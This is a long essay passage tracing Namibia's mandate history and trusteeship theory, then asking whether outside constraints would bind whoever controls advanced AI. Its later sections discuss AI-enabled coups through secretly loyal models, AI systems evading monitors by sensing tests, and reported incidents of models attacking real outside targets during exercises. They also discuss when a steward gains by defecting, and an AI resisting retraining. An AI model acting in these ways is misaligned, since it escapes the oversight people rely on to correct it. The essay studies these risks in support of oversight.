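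The two states' lawyers had also been proud that their clients were not suing for their own benefit, which was the reason they lost. *Public Interests in the International Court of Justice* recounts that their lead counsel, Ernest Gross, told the Court they sought no "narrow material or selfish interest". Judge Philip Jessup, dissenting, gave examples of treaties that already let states sue without proving they had been harmed. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koretsky*, by the Soviet judge Vladimir Koretsky, accuses the majority of revising the 1962 judgment without following the procedure for revision.

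The International Commission of Jurists' *South West Africa* (1966) reports criticism from all over the world. A record published by AALCO, the legal consultative organisation of Asian and African governments, shows that those governments were especially bitter at still having no ruling on apartheid after so much effort and expense. For years afterwards few states brought cases to the Court. Its 1970 remark about obligations owed to all looks partly like an attempt to repair the damage.

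### Dismissing the trustee

On 27 October 1966 the General Assembly removed South Africa, as a court removes a dishonest trustee. It voted 114 to 2, with South Africa and Portugal against, to end the mandate and take responsibility for the territory itself. The Assembly set up a council to govern the territory until independence, but South Africa would not let the council's members in.

South Africa extended apartheid to the territory. In 1964 a government commission had recommended that most black inhabitants be assigned to separate ethnic "homelands", while white farmers kept the best land. In 1967 South Africa put 37 Namibians on trial in Pretoria under a terrorism law that it had passed after their arrest and applied retroactively. One of them, Andimba Toivo ya Toivo, told the judge, "We are Namibians, and not South Africans", and was sentenced to twenty years in prison.

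In 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's presence in South West Africa illegal and asked the International Court of Justice what this meant for other states. The Court answered in *Legal consequences for States of the continued presence of South Africa* (1971). South Africa had objected that nothing in the mandate allowed anyone to revoke it. The Court held that a party may generally end a treaty over a serious breach, and that this right applied even though the mandate did not mention it. It also held that a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that came with them. The judges found by thirteen votes to two that South Africa was in the territory illegally and had to leave, and by eleven to four that UN members must not recognise or support its rule.

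They added that a state in physical control of a territory is liable for what it does there even if it has no title. Without that rule, South Africa could have lost its responsibilities along with its authority.

South Africa rejected the opinion, but Namibians used it. Nine days after it was issued, two Lutheran leaders wrote to the South African prime minister, John Vorster, to complain of human rights violations and call for independence. That December more than 13,000 workers began a strike against the contract labour system, which separated men from their families and stopped them choosing their employers. Employers made some concessions, but the army and police suppressed unrest in the north. The opinion helped people to organise, much as Simmons says treaties do, but Namibians could not vote South Africa's government out.

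### What ended the occupation

The law was the same in 1988 as in 1971, so it cannot by itself explain why South Africa stayed for those seventeen years and then agreed to leave.

Foreign companies continued to profit from mining in the territory despite non-recognition, and the Rössing mine, which opened in 1976, sold uranium to Britain. But non-recognition did prevent South Africa from choosing its own successor. Pretoria held an election in 1978 without the main liberation movement, the South West Africa People's Organisation (SWAPO), and installed an interim government in 1985. No other country recognised either result, so the question of who should govern remained unsettled, as it had under Muzorewa's government in Rhodesia. There was also an alternative. In 1978 the Security Council had adopted Resolution 435, a plan for a ceasefire and an election under UN supervision. South Africa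 accepted the plan in principle but kept giving reasons not to carry it out for ten years.

Sanctions had a slower and less direct effect. In April 1981 the United States, Britain and France vetoed mandatory sanctions over Namibia. The measures that hurt South Africa were mostly a response to apartheid at home. In 1985 foreign banks refused to renew its short-term loans, which made an expensive war harder to afford. A 1977 UN arms embargo kept the South African air force from buying modern fighters, and by 1987 its pilots faced newer Soviet aircraft over Angola.

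SWAPO had begun fighting in August 1966, a month after the Court dismissed the case. It said the judgment left Namibians no choice, though its first guerrillas had entered the country the year before. For a decade they achieved little militarily. Angola's independence from Portugal in 1975 gave them bases across the border. It also led South Africa to invade Angola to keep a left-wing movement from taking power, and Cuba sent troops to defend the new government. South African forces returned repeatedly to attack SWAPO and support UNITA, an Angolan rebel group.

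In late 1987 South African forces defeated an Angolan offensive against UNITA but then failed to take the town of Cuito Cuanavale. Cuba sent reinforcements and in 1988 moved a large force towards the Namibian border. That June Cuban aircraft struck a South African position at the Calueque dam and killed about a dozen soldiers.

Historians and participants disagree about what this fighting decided. Piero Gleijeses, who worked in Cuban, South African and American archives, argues in *Visions of Freedom* (2013) that the Cuban advance forced South Africa out, because it could not have beaten that army without heavier losses than white voters would accept. Leopold Scholtz, in *The SADF in the Border War* (2013), denies that South Africa was beaten. He points out that it had saved UNITA and that the settlement removed the Cubans, which had long been one of South Africa's main aims. Chester Crocker,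 the American diplomat who mediated the talks, gives much of the credit in *High Noon in Southern Africa* (1992) to "linkage", his policy of tying South Africa's departure from Namibia to Cuba's departure from Angola. Gleijeses thinks linkage delayed Namibia's independence by giving South Africa an excuse to stay.

These accounts can be combined. The Cuban advance made it more dangerous for South Africa to stay, while the promise of a Cuban withdrawal helped its government defend leaving at home. Linkage alone had been on offer since 1981 without persuading South Africa to leave, which favours Gleijeses on the timing. But a purely military explanation leaves out the banks, the uprising in South Africa's black townships from 1984, and growing opposition to conscription among young white men. The Soviet Union also wanted to stop paying for the war.

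Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed the settlement in New York on 22 December 1988. It put Resolution 435 into effect from April 1989. On the first day SWAPO fighters crossed the border, and in just over a week South African-led forces killed about 300 of them. The election went ahead in November. About 97 percent of registered voters took part, SWAPO won 57 percent of the vote, and Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990.

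South Africa therefore left mainly because of force and its expense, while non-recognition and the UN plan largely determined what replaced its rule. The process took forty years from the first advisory opinion and nineteen from the ruling that the occupation was illegal. South Africa said it had killed more than 11,000 guerrillas. In 1978 its troops killed about 600 people in a single attack on a SWAPO camp at Cassinga, Angola, where many refugees lived. Far more people died in Angola's civil war, which outside armies had made worse and which lasted until 2002.

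The history of the small port of Walvis Bay suggests that the old mandate still mattered. Britain annexed the port, the best harbour on the coast, in 1878, and it later passed to South Africa as ordinary territory outside the mandate. South Africa kept it when Namibia became independent and gave it up only in 1994, as apartheid was ending. The port's military value also gave South Africa a reason to keep it, so its status outside the mandate may not fully explain the delay. Still, without the mandate South Africa could have claimed the rest of the country on the same grounds.

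### A trust nobody had asked for

The people of South West Africa had not agreed to the trust. The Allies handed them to South Africa, whose government already denied the vote to nearly all its own black population. One argument for taking the territory from Germany was German cruelty, above all the genocide of 1904 to 1908, which killed most of the Herero and perhaps half the Nama. South African officials had collected survivors' testimony in a report published in 1918. In 1926 the white settlers' assembly called for the report to be destroyed because it offended German settlers.

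Trusteeship had served as an excuse for conquest long before this. In *Sovereign Trusteeship and Empire* (*Theoretical Inquiries in Law*, 2015), the historian Andrew Fitzmaurice finds that European colonisers used all the ideas behind Benvenisti's theory: that all people belong to one community, that nobody should waste the earth's resources, and that rulers should consider outsiders' interests.

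The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued in the sixteenth century that strangers have a right to travel and trade, though he thought the Spaniards had abused it. English colonisers in Virginia based a plan on this right. Minutes from a Virginia Company meeting between 1607 and 1609 record a decision to put off justifying the colony in public until the Powhatan people resisted, when the company could call the war defensive. Members expected the size of the next fleet to provoke that resistance. The poet John Donne preached to the company in 1622 that all mankind must see the whole world put to good use, so settlers could take land its inhabitants did not "fill". Another preacher, Robert Gray, said the conquered would be "vanquished to their unspeakable profite and gaine".

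The worst of Fitzmaurice's examples comes from the 1880s, when Travers Twiss, an eminent British jurist, argued that the Congo lacked modern territorial sovereignty and that Europeans could supply it without violating the inhabitants' rights. Twiss was secretly working for King Leopold II of Belgium. At the Berlin Conference, which condemned the slave trade, Leopold won recognition for his Congo Free State. His regime effectively enslaved the population, and several million people died.

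Fitzmaurice compares political concepts to tools, which people can put to new uses, and does not conclude that the idea is beyond rescue. He advises looking at what a speaker is doing with the word. This advice is sensible but hard to apply at the time, since Twiss's readers did not know who was paying him. A more practical test is whether the supposed beneficiaries can refuse.

Indigenous peoples have rarely had that power. Fox-Decent and Ian Dahlman, writing in the same issue of *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*, show that colonial governments treated Indigenous peoples as sovereign when seeking a treaty and as incapable of sovereignty afterwards. A 1957 international labour convention still aimed to integrate them into the surrounding society, which would have ended their existence as separate peoples. Its 1989 replacement dropped that aim and required states to consult them with the objective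 of reaching agreement. Indigenous representatives had wanted a veto, but governments refused. The UN's 2007 declaration went further and recognised a right to self-determination, but for most projects on Indigenous land it still requires states only to consult in order to obtain consent.

In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights distinguished between consulting a people and obtaining its consent. The Saramaka descend from Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the rainforest, where Suriname had granted mining and logging concessions without their agreement. The court held that the state must let them take part in such decisions, give them a reasonable share of the benefits, and have an independent party assess the damage before granting a concession. For large projects with a major impact, it must also obtain their consent. Fox-Decent and Dahlman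 see this as a form of trusteeship that avoids paternalism, because it treats the people as holding some sovereign power of their own within the state. This is better than being a ward, though the Saramaka would still have to rely on Suriname to carry out the judgment.

Benvenisti calls the League's mandates "notorious", but points out that Gandhi, who knew the history of trusteeship well, used the word "trusteeship" to argue that the rich hold their wealth for the poor. Benvenisti thinks "stewardship" would be a worse term, because it carries no warning of abuse. To guard against abuse, he again wants the people affected to have an effective voice.

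Namibians had very little say in decisions about their own country. No Namibian was a party to the 1966 case, and SWAPO had no seat at the talks that produced the 1988 settlement. The General Assembly had tried to give Namibians a voice in 1976 by naming SWAPO their "sole and authentic representative". But in the 1980s SWAPO imprisoned hundreds of its own members in Angola as suspected spies and tortured many of them. Nobody could know whom Namibians would choose to represent them until they voted in 1989.

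Even a fair hearing would not have given the Herero leaders whose petitions Michael Scott carried to New York what they wanted, which was to end South African rule rather than improve it. Benvenisti's minimal duties leave the final decision to the government, so South Africa could have met them and continued to rule the territory.

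## Whether these constraints would bind a steward of advanced AI

South Africa gave up Namibia partly because others could withhold things it needed, such as bank loans, modern aircraft and young men willing to fight. A steward of advanced AI, meaning whoever holds final control over very capable AI, might come to need much less from other people. If AI systems can do the work of engineers, clerks and soldiers, the steward no longer needs those people's cooperation.

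The steward could be a company, a state or a consortium, with people giving the orders and AI carrying them out. It could also be an AI system that governs on people's behalf. Courts can still fine a company, break it up or order it to stop, so it is not yet in a sovereign's position. It would escape the courts only if AI made it stronger than its government, or if the government took its side. A state that controlled the AI would start out with no court above it.

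Legal writing on AI and fiduciary duty has drawn mostly on private law. Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, has argued that companies that collect people's data owe them duties like those a doctor owes patients. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, asks whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can save both humanity and its shareholders. Criddle and Fox-Decent's theory is about states, but one of its main claims, that being right does not by itself give someone the authority to act, applies to any steward. A farmer who has measured a boundary correctly still may not move the fence on her own authority. Similarly, an AI that would make better decisions than a parliament does not gain a right to replace it.

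### What each mechanism needs

| Mechanism | What it requires | People who control advanced AI | An AI system that governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The steward needs others to accept it | A new company or regime does, but an established state mostly does not | At first, while people can still refuse to give it power |
| Reputation and legitimacy | It expects to need others later | Yes today, but less as AI replaces workers and suppliers | Only while people have something it wants |
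| Peer enforcement | Others have comparable strength | Yes, while rivals are close behind | Only if other AI systems or states can match it |
| Refusal from inside | Its orders go through people who can refuse | Yes today, but less as AI takes over their jobs | Only where it cannot do without people |
| All of the above | Others can see a breach | Partly, since much happens inside secret projects | Doubtful, because its reasons may be hard to read |

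Most of these answers depend on when the question is asked. An AI company today needs chips, electricity, investors and skilled staff, and a rival or a regulator can take some of them away. The mechanisms weaken as that need shrinks, and they may weaken before the steward actually becomes more independent.

### As *L* approaches zero

A selfish steward, like a selfish state, keeps a rule only if its future losses from a breach, *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*), are at least as large as the one-time gain, *G*. In the earlier example, where *G* was 10, *L* was 2 and *d* was 0.9, the losses came to 18. If *L* falls to 0.1, the losses come to only 0.9, and the steward would benefit from almost any breach. If *L* is zero, the steward keeps only the rules it gains nothing by breaking.

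Patience can make up for a small *L*, but not for an *L* of zero. The steward complies if *d* is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is about 0.83 when *L* is 2 and 0.99 when *L* is 0.1. An AI system that expected to run for centuries might be that patient.

A steward that can see its independence coming may not wait for it. Suppose *L* starts at 2 but shrinks to a fraction *s* of its previous size in each period, as AI replaces one supplier after another. The total loss is then

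*L* × *d*/(1 − *sd*).

If *L* shrinks by a tenth each period, the total is about 9.5; if it halves each period, the total is about 3.3. In both cases the steward takes the 10, breaking the rule while others can still hurt it. Some breaches, such as a successful coup, also reduce *L* to zero themselves.

If the steward values keeping the rule for its own sake, at *M*, then only *M* weighs against *G* once *L* is gone. Criddle and Fox-Decent could leave motives aside in private law because a judge would deal with the breach. For a steward that needs nobody, compliance depends on its motives or on arrangements that make a breach hard to carry out.

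### OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI, a would-be steward of advanced AI, called itself a fiduciary in its 2018 Charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to stop competing with a careful rival and help it if that rival came close to building AGI first.

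OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its board later controlled a for-profit company. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. Subordinates can restrain a ruler by refusing to cooperate, but here their refusal protected the chief executive from the board that was supposed to supervise him.

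OpenAI then planned to free the company from the nonprofit's control. Opponents wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that the plan would violate the duty owed to the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom it identified as the public. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) assured California's attorney general that under a revised plan the nonprofit would keep control and own a large share of the company. Both attorneys general allowed the revised plan to proceed in October. The company became a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

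The attorneys general obtained substantial conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints and removes the company's directors, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.
- On safety and security, the company's board must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests, under the agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025).
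- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
- At least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The second condition resembles the strict rule against conflicts of interest that binds a trustee. The first is also hard to undo, because a special class of share keeps the Foundation in control of the board even if it sells its whole 26 percent stake (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*).

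Humanity still cannot sue. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance its aims, but it gives no such right to the people the corporation is meant to benefit. Not For Private Gain, in a later comparison of the old and new structures, finds that the attorneys general can oversee how the nonprofit uses its control and whether OpenAI keeps to their twenty requirements, but that the nonprofit will no longer govern AGI once somebody develops it. So two officials can enforce the duty, but they answer to the voters of California and Delaware, states with about half a percent of the world's people, and a farmer in Lowland is no better placed to complain about OpenAI than about Upland.

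Ebrahim reads a tax filing from November 2025 as showing that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Gioino (2026) reported concern that the company would care less about safety now that investors sat on the board. Dropping the word is less dramatic than it sounds, because the 2018 Charter also left it out when it gave the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

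The new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 are a bigger change. According to index.vn, they replaced many of the Charter's commitments with suggestions to the whole industry. The blog post *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* notes that they omit the sentence about fiduciary duty and the promise to stop competing. An ordinary trustee cannot loosen his duties by publishing a newer document. OpenAI left the Charter on its website, and Not For Private Gain had counted it as surviving the restructuring, so the Charter's standing is unclear.

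Courts and officials have meanwhile dealt with OpenAI on other grounds. A jury rejected a $150 billion claim by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, over the company's departure from its original form (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In June, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). These investigations matter to users, but they concern ordinary legal duties rather than a duty to humanity.

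The Foundation met the deadline for a second independent director in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), campaigners complain that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board as well. The Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's 2025 grants at about $41 million, a tiny fraction of that holding. A safety committee that stops a valuable product therefore makes its own charity poorer, though this is not ordinary self-dealing, because the wealth is meant for charity. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted a critic who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business, although the board did try in 2023 and lost within a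 week.

### Replacing the people who refuse

In December 2024 a South Korean commander did not carry out President Yoon's order to drag members out of parliament. Rulers who seize power have always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and any of them might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems able to do this work would remove that check.

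Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly build military and administrative systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which the models would hide during testing and pass on when they helped train their successors. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack far better than anyone who might oppose it.

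Policing by machines would undermine Weingast's account of how citizens restrain a ruler. Citizens could still use a publicly known limit to judge when to act, but the ruler might stay in power even if both groups resisted together.

For some time, an AI-run army would still need people to build its drones, supply its fuel and repair its data centres, and those people could stop work. But a ruler would need far fewer of them than he once needed soldiers, and a few thousand people are easier to select for loyalty than half a million.

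AI systems might also refuse. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. In it, Anthropic observes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed "many hands", and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and to refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The request covers orders from Anthropic itself.

If this training works, it could restrain a ruler better than human conscience does. Millions of copies of a model would refuse the same order at once, which solves the coordination problem that defeats most human resistance. But whoever controls the model's training can replace every refusing copy in one update, as China replaced General Xu Qinxian when he would not lead his army into Beijing. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want outsiders to audit models for secret loyalties, several groups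 to share access to the strongest systems, and governments to buy from more than one developer.

### Rivals who can still strike

Other states may restrain a steward as long as they are strong enough to hurt it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state about to gain an overwhelming lead in AI would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would sabotage its project first. They could spy on it, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since every major power can expect this, none should try for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

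The idea has an advantage over ordinary sanctions because a state that fears for its survival cares so much about stopping the breach that it may act alone, without waiting for thirteen others. Rivals of comparable strength also still exist. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months.

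But the threat works only if rivals can see how far a project has got. Bombers on a runway are much easier to count than improvements in an algorithm, so a government might strike too late or attack a harmless project. Sabotage may also only delay a project. The threat stops working once one side has a secure lead, and a lead of six months could become decisive if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

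Even if deterrence holds, it protects governments rather than their people. Two superpowers could each be too frightened to attack the other while using AI to dominate their own populations. Sabotage by force is also not a lawful countermeasure, so each state would have to judge its own case, at great risk, when deciding whether to use it. Hendrycks and his co-authors plausibly explain how to prevent one state from ruling the rest, but not how to make any state a faithful trustee.

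### Asking for a supervisor

A government can act as a company's superior enforcer if it is willing to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require frontier AI companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also tie new capabilities to progress in safety and limit how fast AI could take part in improving AI.

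As Parekh describes it, this would let government or licensed private testers block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company. Evaluators would have the same access as employees, an arrangement based on bank supervision. A company would have to wait, probably 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The power over internal use matters most for a steward, because a company would not need to sell its best model to escape control.

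Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. These delays set Anthropic back in a close race. But Parekh notes that Amodei calls the steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, and Hobbes's objection applies to them, since whoever imposes a limit on himself can also lift it.

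Anthropic has already released a new version of its safety policy that gave up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not show that the risk was acceptable. This change is among a critic's complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei defends it as necessary flexibility and points to expensive choices the company made for safety, such as delaying a powerful model. Both can be right, because a company that usually chooses well may still be free to choose otherwise.

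Amodei first called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf asked in reply whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. That is a strong objection to voluntary limits but a weaker one to the November proposals, which would give the final decision to someone else. The content of those proposals still matters a great deal. Nathan Calvin, the critic whose list Mowshowitz reproduces, complained that a bill Anthropic had earlier shared with Congress seemed to make it extremely hard for the government to block a company's system.

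Changing the terms on which evaluators work can strengthen outside checks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. For the second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

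METR used this freedom to disagree with Anthropic. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. No relative of the girl with the dishonest uncle had that kind of access to his accounts. METR still cannot order Anthropic to do anything. A law would give a supervisor that power, but not if the steward were the government, because the supervisor would then work for the government it was supposed to supervise.

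### An AI that governs

People might also deliberately give authority to an AI system. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity should eventually hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI must stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

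A passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination and can get out. Supporters of a handover to AI overlook this when they compare it to using self-driving cars once they are safer than human drivers. Amodei similarly distinguishes letting AI finish a task from letting it govern. In Locke's terms, an AI is people's deputy as long as they can dismiss it, however much work it does, and becomes their sovereign once they cannot.

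Mills also quotes Musk's prediction that people will become "like pet Labradors". A well-kept Labrador has a comfortable life, but its owner decides everything and could stop being kind at any time. On the fiduciary theory, this is domination even if the owner never harms it.

People could lose their influence over governments and firms without deciding to give it up. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they depended on them. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages can ignore its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do now. A firm or state that keeps people in charge out of principle may lose to competitors that do not. This could happen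 even if no AI rebels and every system does exactly what its owner asks.

In the compliance condition, *L* falls for the whole population at once. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because they no longer work but keep considerable influence in most democracies through their votes. This is good evidence that political rights can outlast economic usefulness, but weaker evidence about a society where nobody is needed, since pensioners' votes count only because working people run the elections and obey the results. Kulveit and colleagues are convincing about the direction of the pressure but leave its strength uncertain.

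Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, hope to keep *L* above zero through trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they start from a game in which humans and AI systems with conflicting goals each do best by striking first, because neither can trust the other's promises. They would give AI systems the right to hold property, make contracts and sue. An AI could then gain more from continued trade than from war, and people would also gain from keeping the bargain.

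The arrangement needs no superior enforcer if both sides expect the gains to continue. An AI might do everything better than people and still gain by leaving some jobs to them, because its own time and computing power are limited. But its future gains from trade must exceed what it could take by force. Suppose people hold land and energy that an AI could seize for a one-time gain of 100, and that its discount factor *d* is 0.99. If trade is worth 2 to it in each period, future trade is worth 198, so it does not seize them. If people can offer only 0.5 per period, future trade is worth 49.5, so it does.

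Even a successful bargain would make the AI a trading partner rather than a fiduciary. It would owe people only what it had agreed to give them, so a child or a sick person with nothing to sell would have no claim. Salib and Goldstein's proposal could keep the peace while each side can still hurt or help the other, which is valuable, but it would not by itself produce a ruler that governs on everyone's behalf.

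### Can anyone check its reasons?

An AI system differs from every earlier ruler in that people partly choose its motives. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. It does so because training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to correct it. Anthropic wants this priority to hold whether or not Claude accepts this reasoning. Claude may refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage or try to escape in order to prevent its own correction.

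For a fiduciary, this amounts to a duty not to prevent its own dismissal. Someone must then constrain the people who can dismiss it. A model that refuses to help its developer seize power, but does not resist retraining, will stop a dishonest developer only until the next version. The alternative is a model that resists retraining whenever it judges its developer to be corrupt, which would be far more dangerous if the model's judgment were bad. Anthropic's choice is reasonable while nobody can verify a model's values, but it makes outside supervision of the developer more important.

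Training also does not reliably produce the intended conduct. In a security exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make an attack less likely. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. A steward's stated principles are therefore poor evidence of what it will do during a task.

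Developers can run an AI through the same situation thousands of times, read the text in which it works through a problem, and study its internal activity. Nobody can examine a king in these ways. Leib and Galoob thought a state's motives were too hard to discover for international law to depend on them, but an AI's motives might be easier to discover.

So far the evidence falls short of that hope. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of their training or safeguards. They judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their main reason for judging the risk low would not apply to a steward stronger than everyone else.

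The usual way to monitor an AI agent is to have another AI review its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make this possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of one new Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason, just as police who expect inspectors may choose forms of abuse that leave no marks.

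The volume of material is a further obstacle. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that were supposed to be offline, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, which would have taken one person more than 75 working years at a minute each. The wider search found no other case as serious, but people had to rely on one Anthropic model's account of another's conduct.

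### Before the steward stops needing anyone

Outside constraints therefore lapse when a steward stops depending on others. Recognition, reputation, sanctions and refusal all work by withholding something, so they fail against a steward that wants nothing others have. Its legal duties would survive, as South Africa's did, but Namibia became free only after South Africa's presence there had become too hard to sustain, and nobody could put that pressure on a steward that didn't need banks or conscripts. The calculation with a shrinking *L* makes this conclusion worse, because a steward may defect while it still appears dependent.

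The other conclusion is that while the steward still needs other people, they can set its duties and keep it dependent on them. With a *G* of 10 and a *d* of 0.9, a breach is unprofitable if others can impose a loss of only about 1.1 per period. They must control something the steward cannot replace, but they do not need to match its strength. Several independent bodies could each hold a key without which the strongest models will not run. Different suppliers could provide the chips, the power and the software for an army. A law could forbid a company to use a new model internally until a supervisor agrees.

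Such arrangements hold only if the steward cannot remove them alone. Ulysses stayed tied up because his sailors ignored his orders to release him, and OpenAI's Foundation keeps its power over the company's board partly because the company cannot rewrite the special shares to the Foundation's disadvantage. A 14-day wait that Anthropic may cancel gives no one else the power to hold Anthropic to it. Nor would the steward be constrained by a key it can copy or by a supplier whose part its AI can learn to make.

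The second conclusion is more persuasive for companies, which governments can still compel and which need outside money and chips. It is less persuasive for a state that controls both the AI and the police, because the state could dismantle most domestic safeguards itself and rivals would have to defend the rest. Keeping an AI system dependent on others may work for a while even if it is much more capable than everyone around it, but people would be relying on having thought of every way it could escape that dependence before the system, a better strategist, did. The goals they had managed to teach it would then matter more than any key they held.

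Preserving dependence also carries a competitive risk. A developer that waits 90 days, or an army that keeps people in every chain of command, may fall behind a rival that does not. Amodei's September plan therefore included coordination with China, and his November essay welcomes an agreement between the two governments to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not give either government control over the other's systems.
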